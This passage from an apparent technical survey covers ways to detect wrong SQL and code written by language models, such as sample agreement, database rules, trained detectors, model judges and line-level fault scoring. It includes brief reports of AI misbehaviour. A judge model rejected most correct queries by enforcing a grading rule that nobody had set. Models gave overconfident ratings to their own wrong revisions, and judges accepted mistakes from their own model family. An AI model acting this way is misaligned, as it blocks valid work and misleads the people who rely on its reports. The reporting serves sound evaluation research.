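| Main model | Second model | Right outputs accepted, main model alone | Right outputs accepted, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% |

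Part of the gain may come from better programs, because the combined system also picks its answer from the pooled samples. A second model doesn't always help, though. For gpt-oss-120B, adding samples from a smaller model of the same family left the correlation between entropy and correctness almost unchanged, at about −0.67.

Wei and colleagues also tested token-level entropy over the whole program. Its correlation with correctness ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 depending on the model, so for some models higher entropy was associated with more correct programs. The correlation for entropy over behaviour stayed between −0.60 and −0.74.

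### Using a cheap score to trigger a rewrite

If a score suggests that a program is wrong, the system could have the model write another program before the user sees anything. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* with three small models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They first compared scores that need only one output: mean token entropy, stated confidence and a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The correlations with correctness were weak, from −0.09 to −0.48. The one method that did well for two of the models ran several samples against the benchmark's real tests, which a deployed system doesn't have.

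They then used the classifier to trigger rewrites, with up to five attempts until the score looked safe. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six configurations and rose by 6 in the other. The score flagged many correct programs, and the random rewrites replaced some of them with wrong ones. Rewriting until the program passed the tests raised accuracy in all six configurations, by 6 to 26 points, but those tests appear to be the same ones that graded the final program, so this policy was very unlikely to lower accuracy. Half of the configurations also used only 31 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by about 3 points. The study is weak evidence about large models, but any score that flags many correct outputs carries the same risk, because an automatic rewrite may break a correct program that a human reviewer could leave unchanged.

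### Reading an agent's whole run

An agent tries a query, looks at the result or error message, and revises. Its final query may look certain even if it came after three failed joins and an empty table. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) therefore use the whole run as evidence in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*. After every step, a small text classifier reads the question and all the reasoning, SQL and results so far, and estimates the chance that the run will end in a correct answer. A second classifier estimates whether the database can answer the question at all.

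The researchers trained them on thousands of recorded runs, cutting each run off after every step and labelling each partial run with the full run's outcome. Unlike the other scores in this section, this method therefore needs labelled examples from the agent it monitors.

The classifier was tested on five agents answering questions about intensive-care records. Its AUROC for predicting correctness ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. For GPT-4o, AUROC was 0.705 from the question alone, before the agent had acted, and 0.762 at the end, so most of the classifier's predictive power came from the question's difficulty. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.898 after a single step. On GPT-4o-mini, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.565, compared with 0.787 for the classifier.

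With GPT-4o and a low penalty for mistakes, the complete system raised the accuracy of delivered answers from 54% to 69%, while coverage fell from 84% to 55%. It could also stop runs that were likely to fail, which saved 13% to 28% of all steps across the agents with almost no loss in reliability.

Failures were easiest to detect in the weakest agents, because their runs were full of error messages. GPT-4o's failed runs looked more like its successful ones. Song and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as agents improve, and all five agents they studied are already well behind current models.

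### How many samples are enough

Token probabilities cost almost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. Agreement multiplies the cost of generation and adds the cost of running every output. In *Code Is More Than Text*, with Qwen3-14B as the generator, token entropy took 2.3 seconds per problem, self-written tests 3.1 seconds and comparing sampled programs 7.1 seconds. The number of samples varies widely between studies:

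| Method | Outputs per request | Inputs per program |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | none |
| Agreement, Venkat and Anjali | 5 | one database |
| Behaviour and distance, He and colleagues | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour, Ren and colleagues | 100 | up to 20 |

A detector in daily use seems to need only a few sampled programs and inputs. He et al. found that three of each kept about 93% of the AUROC they got with ten of each, and took about 2 seconds per task instead of 5.7. Using more than ten brought no measurable gain. However, the samples must be free to differ. With GPT-4o-mini, AUROC was 0.78 at a low randomness setting and 0.85 at a higher one.

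A system can also decide how many samples to draw as it goes along. Adaptive Consistency, a method that *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares the leading answer with the runner-up after each sample and stops once the leader is very probably the model's most frequent answer. Suppose the system requires 95% certainty and starts with no preference between the two. After three matching answers the certainty is 94%, and after four it is 97%, so it stops. If the fifth sample is the first to disagree, as in the four-to-one split, the system would already have stopped. If the disagreement comes earlier, the certainty at four to one is only 89%, and the system needs a lead of six to one to stop.

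*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several variants. One stops sampling when the most recent answers all agree, and another shares a fixed budget among many requests, giving more samples to the doubtful ones. A third also considers the model's confidence in each answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence too, and on five reasoning benchmarks it cut the average number of samples from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full vote. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model answer once by reasoning in words and once by writing a program, and can stop if the two answers match.

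These stopping rules are designed to find the model's most frequent answer with few samples, not to estimate whether that answer is right. They stop soonest when every sample agrees, even if every sample is wrong. The reduction in samples they achieve on reasoning problems may not carry over to SQL or code.

### When the model makes the same mistake every time

Wei and colleagues measured how often a model's samples share the same wrong behaviour. They drew six programs for each of the easier LiveCodeBench problems and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. In 31% of these cases for GLM4-9B, and 49% for Qwen3-8B, five or six of the programs were wrong in the same way. Agreement would have been at least 0.8, and no agreement threshold could separate these programs from correct ones. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%, because the two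 models usually made different mistakes.

A second model helps less when the mistake comes from the data. Venkat and Anjali give an example, modelled on cases from practice, in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The correct answer is 213. The query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first characters of the site number. Five samples would probably all return 2, with high token probabilities and an agreement of 1.0. Five samples from another model would probably do the same, unless someone had given it information about the column.

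## Signals from outside the generator: rules, trained detectors and model judges

The query for the chemical sites would pass any check based on agreement or token probabilities. To catch such a mistake, a detector needs evidence that the generator didn't produce. Some of this evidence is in the database. For example, a simple rule can check whether a filter matches any rows. Researchers also train detectors on past labelled queries, or ask a language model to judge the finished query.

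### Rules that check a query against the database

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, defined 14 warning signals for generated SQL. Nine need only the database, and five come from a language model. One of their examples is a BIRD question about how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch of a bank. The generator wrote roughly this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.client_id)
FROM client c
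JOIN account a ON c.client_id = a.account_id
JOIN district d ON a.district_id = d.district_id
WHERE d.A2 = 'jesenik' AND c.gender = 'Female';
```

The query returns 0, and the correct answer is 26. At least four of the database rules find something wrong with it:

- The abnormal-result rule runs the whole query and objects if the result is empty or has a column of nothing but zeros or nulls. Here the only value is 0.
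- The empty-predicate rule runs each filter separately and counts the rows. Both filters match nothing, because the database stores "Jesenik" and "F".
- The join-predicate rule accepts a join only if the schema links the two columns, or if both refer to the same key in a third table. Client numbers and account numbers meet neither condition.
- The join-tree rule looks for the smallest set of linked tables that covers the columns the query needs. Here that is `client` and `district`, so `account` is unnecessary.

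Correcting the two filter values would only change the answer to 23, because the join would still pair each client with whichever account has the same number. That answer looks as reasonable as 26, and with the filters corrected, only the join rules would give any warning.

Gong and colleagues tested the signals on BIRD with several text-to-SQL systems, all of which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

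| Signal | DIN-SQL (39% right) | MAC-SQL (60% right) | CHESS (68% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is empty, or a column is all zeros or nulls | 99.7% / 37% | 100% / 7% | 98% / 13% |
| Empty predicate | 96% / 47% | 76% / 8% | 81% / 11% |
| Invalid join predicate | 100% / 0.1% | 93% / 2% | 100% / 0.4% |
| Unnecessary table in a join | 74% / 16% | 62% / 10% | 55% / 9% |
| Value also occurs in a better-fitting column | 66% / 6% | 58% / 5% | 39% / 6% |
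| Model's own yes/no check | 87% / 43% | 65% / 8% | 50% / 16% |
| All 14 signals combined | 82% / 76% | 63% / 45% | 53% / 45% |

The best rules are rarely wrong when they flag a query, but they catch few of the mistakes that better systems make. Flagging unnecessary joins gives many false alarms because an extra table often leaves the result unchanged. Precision also depends on the data. On Spider, queries with empty or otherwise abnormal results were wrong only 59% to 74% of the time, partly because some of the reference queries also return nothing, such as one that searches for "timmothy".

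*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these counts and reported that the nine database rules detect 45% to 60% of silent errors, in about 30 milliseconds per query. Those percentages are too high because they match the sum of the errors that each rule caught, which counts a query twice if it sets off two rules. The same sum for DIN-SQL would come to 117% of its errors.

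The sales manager's query would normally pass all nine rules. Its filter matches 1,912 rows, it has no join, and its result isn't zero. Nothing in the database shows that the manager wanted to count each customer once.

### Combining the signals without labels

Gong and colleagues treat each signal as a voter that votes "wrong" when it fires and abstains otherwise. They add three voters that vote "right": one when no signal has fired, one when no database signal has fired, and one when no model signal has fired. A statistical model then estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of votes across many queries, without using any correct labels. This technique, called weak supervision, gives each query a probability of being wrong, and the researchers train the final detector on those probabilities.

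A calculation with known labels shows how votes from different rules combine into stronger evidence. Of the MAC-SQL queries that ran, 601 were wrong and 903 were right, so the odds that a query is wrong start at 601/903 = 0.666. The empty-predicate rule fired on 47 of the wrong queries and 15 of the right ones, which makes it 4.71 times as likely to fire on a wrong query as on a right one. The join-tree rule fired on 61 wrong and 37 right queries, which makes it 2.48 times as likely to fire on a wrong one. If both rules fire on a query, and they are independent, the odds become 0.666 × 4.71 × 2.48 = 7.8, or a probability of 89%. But an empty predicate and an empty result usually have the same cause, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice. The model therefore also has to estimate which signals tend to fire together.

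The combination found 45% of CHESS's errors, compared with 16% for Claude's yes/no check, but it ranked queries no better than asking Claude for a probability (AUROC 0.63 and 0.64, respectively). The two were also level on MAC-SQL. The combination was clearly ahead only on DIN-SQL, the weakest system, where its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.73. For better systems, most of the gain in recall therefore came from flagging more queries, and a different threshold on Claude's probability might have done the same.

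### Training a detector on other generators' mistakes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, built an early detector that doesn't depend on any particular generator. It works in four steps:

1. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, reads the question and the query.
2. A parser draws a tree of each, showing the grammar of the question and the nesting of the query's clauses.
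3. A graph network passes information between neighbouring points in each tree and summarises the tree as a list of numbers.
4. A small final network turns the two summaries into a probability that the query is right.

A generator makes different mistakes on databases it has trained on than on new ones. The researchers therefore split Spider's training databases in half, trained each generator on one half and collected its mistakes on the other. Collecting mistakes this way, rather than on familiar databases, raised the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87 for a generator called NatSQL.

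They then tested whether a detector trained on one generator's queries could find another's mistakes. The first column of results gives the better of two measures from the generator itself: its probability for the query, and how much its scores varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

| Generator under test | Generator's own score | Detector trained on this generator | Detector trained on another |
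|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77–0.78 |
| RESDSQL | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NatSQL | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |

The detector kept most of its advantage when the generator changed, so different generators must make many of the same kinds of mistake. The test databases were also all new to the detector. The trees helped less than expected from the design, raising recall on wrong queries by about eight percentage points on average but AUROC by less than 0.01.

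The detector's input left out the schema because adding table and column names made the detector worse. Chen and colleagues explain that Spider's questions usually mention the columns by name, so the detector could do well without information about the rest of the database. That wouldn't hold for a database with opaque column names such as A2 and A3.

### How to prompt a judge and read a probability from it

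A verifier, or judge, is often a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. Richardson gives the model the schema, the question, BIRD's hint and the query, in that order. The instructions tell it to act as a strict SQL reviewer and answer with one word, YES or NO. The score comes from the probabilities of YES and NO as the first word, which carry more information than the answer alone. For example, if YES has a probability of 0.24 and NO has 0.72, the judge's probability that the query is right is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.72) = 0.25.

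Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities, so Richardson asked Claude for a whole number from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100. An OpenAI judge he prompted the same way still ranked queries better than agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.709.

The prompt can also have the model check parts of the query. One of the prompts by Gong and colleagues has the model match each phrase in the question to a clause in the SQL, then answer yes or no for each pair. In the manager's case, the model would compare "how many customers" with `COUNT(customer_id)`.

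Giving a judge more context doesn't always help. In one of Richardson's tests, a judge with only the question and the query scored 0.692. Adding the schema barely changed the score (0.688), while adding the hint raised it to 0.724. He takes this as a sign that the judge mostly checks whether the calculation fits the question and rarely looks up details of the database.

### Judges compared with sampling signals

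Richardson used 800 BIRD questions over eight databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and each detector scored the query that appeared most often. All of the detectors faced the same queries:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Agreement on results | 0.613 |
| Agreement on query structure | 0.619 |
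| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.669 |
| Agreement on the exact text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

All three judges beat the best sampling signal by more than chance would explain. Combining GPT-4o with agreement gave 0.754, slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. Adding a second judge from another company helped more, because the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.43. On 490 Spider questions, GPT-4o again beat the best sampling signal by more than chance would explain, 0.712 to 0.618, but GPT-4o-mini's lead was too small to be sure of.

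The judge's lead over agreement was larger on simple queries than on complicated ones, because GPT-4o-mini often gave the same wrong answer every time to a simple question. GPT-4o did best on questions that need a nested query (AUROC 0.82) or arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages (0.81). It reached only 0.64 on questions whose reference query uses DISTINCT, and the models tested on NL2SQL-BUGs almost never identified errors involving DISTINCT. On questions that need grouping, GPT-4o scored 0.61, below the 0.65 for agreement.

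To see what this means for a gate, Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half:

| Highest selective risk aimed for | Agreement | All signals combined |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | no usable threshold | answers 9%, of which 14% are wrong |
| 30% | no usable threshold | answers 27%, of which 24% are wrong |
| 40% | no usable threshold | answers 58%, of which 38% are wrong |

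The first row is based on about 36 answered questions, so its 14% is very uncertain. The generator was wrong on 55% of the questions overall, which makes a low selective risk hard to reach with any detector. A current generator would get far fewer questions wrong.

### Trained verifiers on new databases

Calling a large model for every query costs money, so Richardson also trained smaller verifiers on 6,400 labelled examples. He tested them on databases they knew, then left out one database at a time and tested them on that one:

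| Verifier | Known databases | New databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using text features, token probability and agreement | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o without training | – | 0.710 |

On known databases, the trained verifiers were about as good as GPT-4o. The simplest of them let the system answer 21% of questions at a target risk of 20%, compared with 9% for the GPT-4o judge. On new databases, they lost most of their advantage over guessing by agreement. Adding Spider's 20 databases to the training set raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only to 0.682, and training the model to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning lowered its score to 0.564.

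Part of the drop may be due to the way he averaged the scores. Each figure for new databases is the mean of eight per-database scores. GPT-4o, which he had not trained for the task, scored 0.710 by that method but 0.770 when he pooled all the questions. If the scores for known databases are pooled, the real drop is probably closer to 0.07 than to 0.13.

Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, had more success with far more varied data. They sampled 32 queries for each of BIRD's 9,411 training questions, labelled the ones that ran by execution match, and trained verifiers to answer "Yes" or "No", using the probability of "Yes" as the score. On the development questions, which use different databases, the verifier chose the best of 32 queries from a 7-billion-parameter generator. Accuracy rose from 63.9% for a single query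 to 68.9%, compared with 67.0% for choosing the most common result. Picking a correct query whenever one was available would have given 80.6%. Larger verifiers improved accuracy little, from 67.7% with one billion parameters to 68.2% with 32 billion.

This shows that some of what a verifier learns carries over to new databases, but choosing among queries is easier than a gate's task. The verifier only has to compare answers to the same question. A gate also has to determine whether the best answer to a hard question is more doubtful than the best answer to an easy one, and Tritto and colleagues didn't measure that.

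### Asking a model to correct its own query

A system can also ask the generator to review and revise a query instead of scoring it. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini do this once for each query and state its confidence in the result. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 99% of the revised queries, and more than half of those were wrong. The confidences had an AUROC of 0.637. No threshold could separate out a large group of doubtful queries, because nearly all the confidences were near the top of the scale.

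Gong and colleagues found a similar result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model was asked to debug queries from a basic prompt without any information about possible errors, it repaired 22 and broke 21. When it received the warning signals one at a time, and a final check chose between the old query and the new one, it repaired 66 and broke 16.

### Judges that are weaker than the generator or share its mistakes

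GPT-4o-mini judged queries from the stronger GPT-4.1-mini less accurately than its own, with a drop of 0.047. Richardson attributed this to subtler errors in the stronger model's queries. But agreement also became less accurate on those queries, falling by 0.034 (from 0.675 to 0.641), so most of the judge's drop may reflect queries that are harder for any detector to rank.

Research outside SQL also supports his explanation. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As the generators got stronger, the verifiers caught a much smaller share of the errors and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct answers. GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for verifying strong generators' answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult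 mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct and could not identify stronger models' errors.

Even a strong judge can share the generator's mistakes. Gong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how likely each SQL query it had written was to be right, and it gave at least 82% of the wrong ones a probability above 0.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 21 models and found that strong ones were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or from a model in the same family. Using a judge from a different family brought the largest gains.

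In Richardson's test, though, using a judge from the same provider as the generator did little visible harm. GPT-4o judged queries from a smaller OpenAI model almost as well as Claude did. The benefit came from using both judges, since each caught errors that the other missed.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, offered no advantage over Opus. Song discarded one run because its records might not be genuine model output,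 and couldn't verify the other same-model records. Because the errors were planted, the study also can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

### Newer judges on SQL

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) compares four judges with human labels. The pipeline they studied writes test questions and queries for a telecom company's customer table. It accepts a query mainly when at least two of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) get the same result, so most of the errors that reach the judge are ones this check missed.

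The researchers report Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce. A judge that approves everything has a κ of 0, even if 90% of the queries are right, and perfect agreement gives 1. They used 234 queries chosen mostly because the original judge had flagged them, and a random sample of 200:

| Judge | κ, mostly flagged queries | κ, random queries | Cost per 1,000 queries |
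|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (the original judge) | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

On the random sample, Qwen's verdict matched the human label for 196 of 200 queries. This is much better than Richardson's results, but the queries are also easier to judge because they use a single table and need no joins.

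The original judge rejected 77% of the correct queries in the first set, the opposite of the problem that theory would predict for a weak judge. Its prompt included the first ten rows of the result, and one column held codes such as "E" and "z". The judge treated only A to D as valid grades and rejected queries for including the others, although nobody had asked to exclude them. Removing the result rows from the prompt raised κ to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the wrong queries. None of four alternative prompts brought it close to the newer models.

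Combining GPT-4o-mini with a better judge, GPT-5.4-mini, made the results worse. Rejecting a query only when both judges rejected it gave a κ of 0.57, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right about 142 of them. When GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed, one was right 12 times and the other 7, so each corrected some of the other's errors. Liu, Wu and Fang recommend counting how often each judge is right in such disagreements on a small labelled set before combining judges. Their preferred system accepts a verdict when GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus all agree, and leaves the other queries to a person. The three agreed on 90% of the queries, which gave a κ of 0.79.

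They also ran the four judges on 106 human-written reference queries from BIRD's financial database. At least one judge flagged 65 of them, and the researchers confirmed that 27 of those were faulty. Qwen had flagged 85% of the 27. The researchers didn't examine the references that every judge had passed, so the 85% doesn't account for any faults that all four missed.

### Newer judges on code

Judges seem less reliable when they can't run the programs they assess. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on whether they could tell if short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and prompts that asked for more than a verdict made this worse. When one model had to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs on two of the three benchmarks, but it rejected more of the correct ones. A gate that relied on it would miss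 very few faulty programs but raise a great many false alarms.

*Delulu* (2026) had four frontier models judge pairs of code completions, one valid and one containing something invented, such as a nonexistent function. The best judge, GPT-5.2-Codex, was right about both completions in 56% to 90% of pairs. These figures probably understate its ability, because a model created the pairs and some of the "invented" completions may have been valid. All four judges did worst on imports, where they had to know whether a software package exists. A rule can check this by looking up the package or trying to load it.

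## Finding the step or line that is wrong

A rule that finds a nonexistent package also shows the reviewer which line to fix, but most of the detectors described so far give one score for the whole output. A reviewer who receives a 40-line program with a 30% chance of error still has to read all 40 lines. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed programmers a design with a single score for a whole program. The programmers generally disliked it, and one pointed out that any score below 100% would mean debugging anyway. A score for each line or clause would let the reviewer start with the most doubtful part.

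### Why faulty lines are hard to label

Researchers can label a whole program by running its tests, but a failed test doesn't show which line caused the failure. Take a Python version of the sales manager's faulty query:

```
ids = [o.customer_id for o in orders if o.year == 2023]
return len(ids)
```

The code returns 1,912 instead of 1,340. A programmer could fix the second line by writing `len(set(ids))`, or the first by collecting the customer numbers in a set instead of a list. *Where's the Bug?* (2025) defines a line as faulty if changing it would remove the bug, so both lines are faulty by that definition. If only one is labeled faulty, a detector that flags the other gets no credit.

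Some faults have no line to flag because the error is something left out, such as a missing filter, the most common real defect that Zhu and Choi found.

An early mistake affects everything that depends on it. If the revenue or the number of customers is wrong, a later line that correctly divides one by the other still gives the wrong average. Even an error message can point to the wrong place. *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that fails in its ORDER BY clause because the table it refers to has no `engagement_count` column. The mistake is in an earlier JOIN clause, which brought in the wrong table.

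### Labels from the smallest repair

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, labelled the lines of generated programs by repairing them:

1. GPT-4o writes a program, and the benchmark's hidden tests show whether it works.
2. If it fails, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 try to repair it with as few changes as possible. Their prompts include the failed tests and, where one exists, a correct solution.
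3. The researchers keep the repairs that pass every test and choose the one that changes or adds the fewest lines.
4. They compare the original with the repaired version token by token. A token is wrong if the repair changed it, removed it or put something new directly in front of it.
5. A line is right only if all its tokens are right. In a program that passed its tests, every line is right.

The 1,775 problems came from four benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short functions, LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, and RepoCod contains functions from popular projects on GitHub. GPT-4o solved 822 of the problems. The two repair models fixed 434 of its 953 failures, and the researchers compared another 112 with the benchmarks' own solutions. They discarded the remaining 407, nearly all from LiveCodeBench, so the hardest failures are probably missing from the data.

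A label locates the fault more precisely when the repair is small. On HumanEval+, the models' repairs affected an average of 7.5 tokens, or 16% of the program. On LiveCodeBench they affected 97 tokens, or 46%, which suggests that many of those programs took a wrong approach and had no single faulty line. Where the researchers had to fall back on RepoCod's own solution, 64% of the program counted as wrong.

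In his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) used much the same method on LiveCodeBench programs written by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B. When a repair only added code, he marked the nearest line after the addition as faulty. He checked 100 labelled examples by hand, and in nearly 90% of them the labels matched the bug's location. He decided against planting bugs in correct programs, which would have been simpler, because planted bugs may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

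A team can also train a model to find faulty lines without labelling individual lines. *Where's the Bug?* describes a small component that trains on programs labelled only as buggy or not. It learns how much weight to give each token when judging the whole program, and a line's score is the sum of its tokens' weights. Across eight benchmarks, its top-ranked line was the faulty one 34.6% more often, on average, than with earlier methods.

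### Labels for the clauses of a query

In SQL, the clause is a convenient unit, larger than a token and smaller than the query. Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPER*, wrote software that labels clauses automatically in two ways:

- If a generated query returns the wrong result, the software draws the syntax tree of that query and of the reference query, finds the first clause that differs, and puts the reference's version in its place. If the repaired query runs, the original clause gets the label "wrong". If not, the software moves on to the next difference.
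- If a generated query is right, the software damages part of it and keeps the damaged version if it returns a different result.

In the manager's query, the first clause that differs is SELECT, which is also where the fault is. But the software checks only that a repaired query runs, not that it returns the right answer. Suppose the manager asks for the date of the latest order in 2023. The reference query takes the maximum date. The generated query sorts the dates and keeps the first, which works just as well, but it filters on the wrong year. The first clause that differs is again SELECT, so SELECT would be labeled wrong even though the only error is in WHERE.

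This procedure produced over 90,000 pairs of right and wrong clauses from BIRD, Spider and a set of synthetic questions. Ban and colleagues used them to train a model with 9 billion parameters to score clauses. They held back a tenth of the data and tested several methods on the failed queries in it:

| Method | Wrong clause ranked first | Wrong clause in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.9% | 76.3% |
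| Starting from the last clause | 9.8% | 53.5% |
| Model trained on whole-query labels | 25.9% | 71.5% |
| Untrained base model, asked to find the fault | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| Model trained on clause labels | 84.5% | 96.6% |

A model trained only to judge whole queries was no better than chance at finding the faulty clause. A model trained on clause labels did better than chance, but it beat the prompted base model by less than two percentage points. That comparison favored the trained model, because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels.

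The top-three results are not very informative, since a random order already reaches 76%. A typical query in this test seems to have only about four clauses, which a reviewer can read without help. The method should be more useful on long queries, but it treats a nested subquery as part of the clause that contains it, so in a heavily nested query the flagged clause could be most of the text.

Lee and colleagues find faulty clauses by running the query in stages. They start with FROM and its joins, then add WHERE, grouping, and the remaining clauses in the order a database processes them. At each stage they record the kind of change, such as lost rows or a different number of columns. If the final result differs from the reference result in the same way, they label the clause added at that stage as faulty. For example, if the final result is missing rows and the WHERE clause removed rows,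 they label WHERE as faulty. But a correct WHERE clause also removes rows, so it can be labeled faulty when a bad join caused the missing rows.

They used these labels, together with labels traced from error messages, to train a generator with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on BIRD was 71.3%, compared with 68.5% when every clause in a query received the same reward. The gain shows that the labels are informative, but not how many of them are right. Some detectors, such as the database rule that looks for filters matching no rows, need no clause labels.

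### Five ways to score a line

Gros and Devanbu compared five ways to estimate the chance that a line is right, meaning that the smallest repair leaves it unchanged:

- **Token probability.** The line's score is the lowest probability among its tokens.
- **Repeated samples.** The generator writes five more programs. Each token's score is the share of those programs that contain it in the matching place, and the line's score is the average over its tokens.
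- **Stated confidence.** The generator reviews its finished program and writes a number between 0 and 1 for every line.
- **Small probe.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The small probe uses the hidden states of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.
- **Large probe.** This is the same classifier with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters.

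The Qwen models process the finished program, so the probes work on GPT-4o's code without access to GPT-4o's hidden states. Each probe reduces a token's hidden state to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes the highest value of each number across the line's tokens and turns those 32 values into a probability.

The main measure is the Brier skill score, the improvement over always guessing the average, where 0 means no improvement, 1 means perfect and a negative score means worse than that guess. The researchers calculated it before and after rescaling the probabilities against labelled examples. These are the line-level results for GPT-4o's code:

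| Method | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Repeated samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Small probe | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Large probe | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Token probabilities were close to useless for finding wrong lines, even after rescaling. GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked lines almost as well as the probes did, but its numbers are not reliable without rescaling. The probes needed little correction because they had already been trained on the same kind of labels. The large probe did better still on code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a skill of 0.33 and an AUROC of 0.83. Gros and Devanbu suggest that this weaker generator makes more mistakes, and possibly more obvious ones.

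These results mix programs from all four benchmarks, which probably makes the probes look better than they are. Based on the researchers' counts, about half of the tokens in the RepoCod programs are wrong, compared with about 2% in HumanEval+. A probe that had only learned to tell these two benchmarks' programs apart would still beat guessing the average error rate for every token.

The researchers also calculated the skill on each benchmark separately. For this test they trained the probes only on the other three benchmarks. The table gives line-level skill for GPT-4o after rescaling:

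| Benchmark | Token probability | Repeated samples | Stated confidence | Small probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The probes lost most of their skill on code from a benchmark outside their training data. On RepoCod, the most realistic of the four benchmarks, the better probe reached 0.08, even after rescaling against labelled RepoCod programs. Stated confidence was the best method on the three sets of self-contained problems but was nearly useless on RepoCod. Its score of 0.36 on HumanEval+ is based on only 24 faulty programs.

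Repeated sampling did best on RepoCod, with a skill of 0.19. It needs no training and only a few labels for the rescaling, so it is a sensible starting point for a team that works on a large code base. However, it compares text rather than behaviour, so a sample that uses a different variable name lowers the score of every line where the variable occurs. A probe adds less delay and may be worth training once the team has labelled some of its own code. Neither generator was at the frontier even in 2025, so the methods may rank differently for a current model.

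### Screening the output, then ranking its lines

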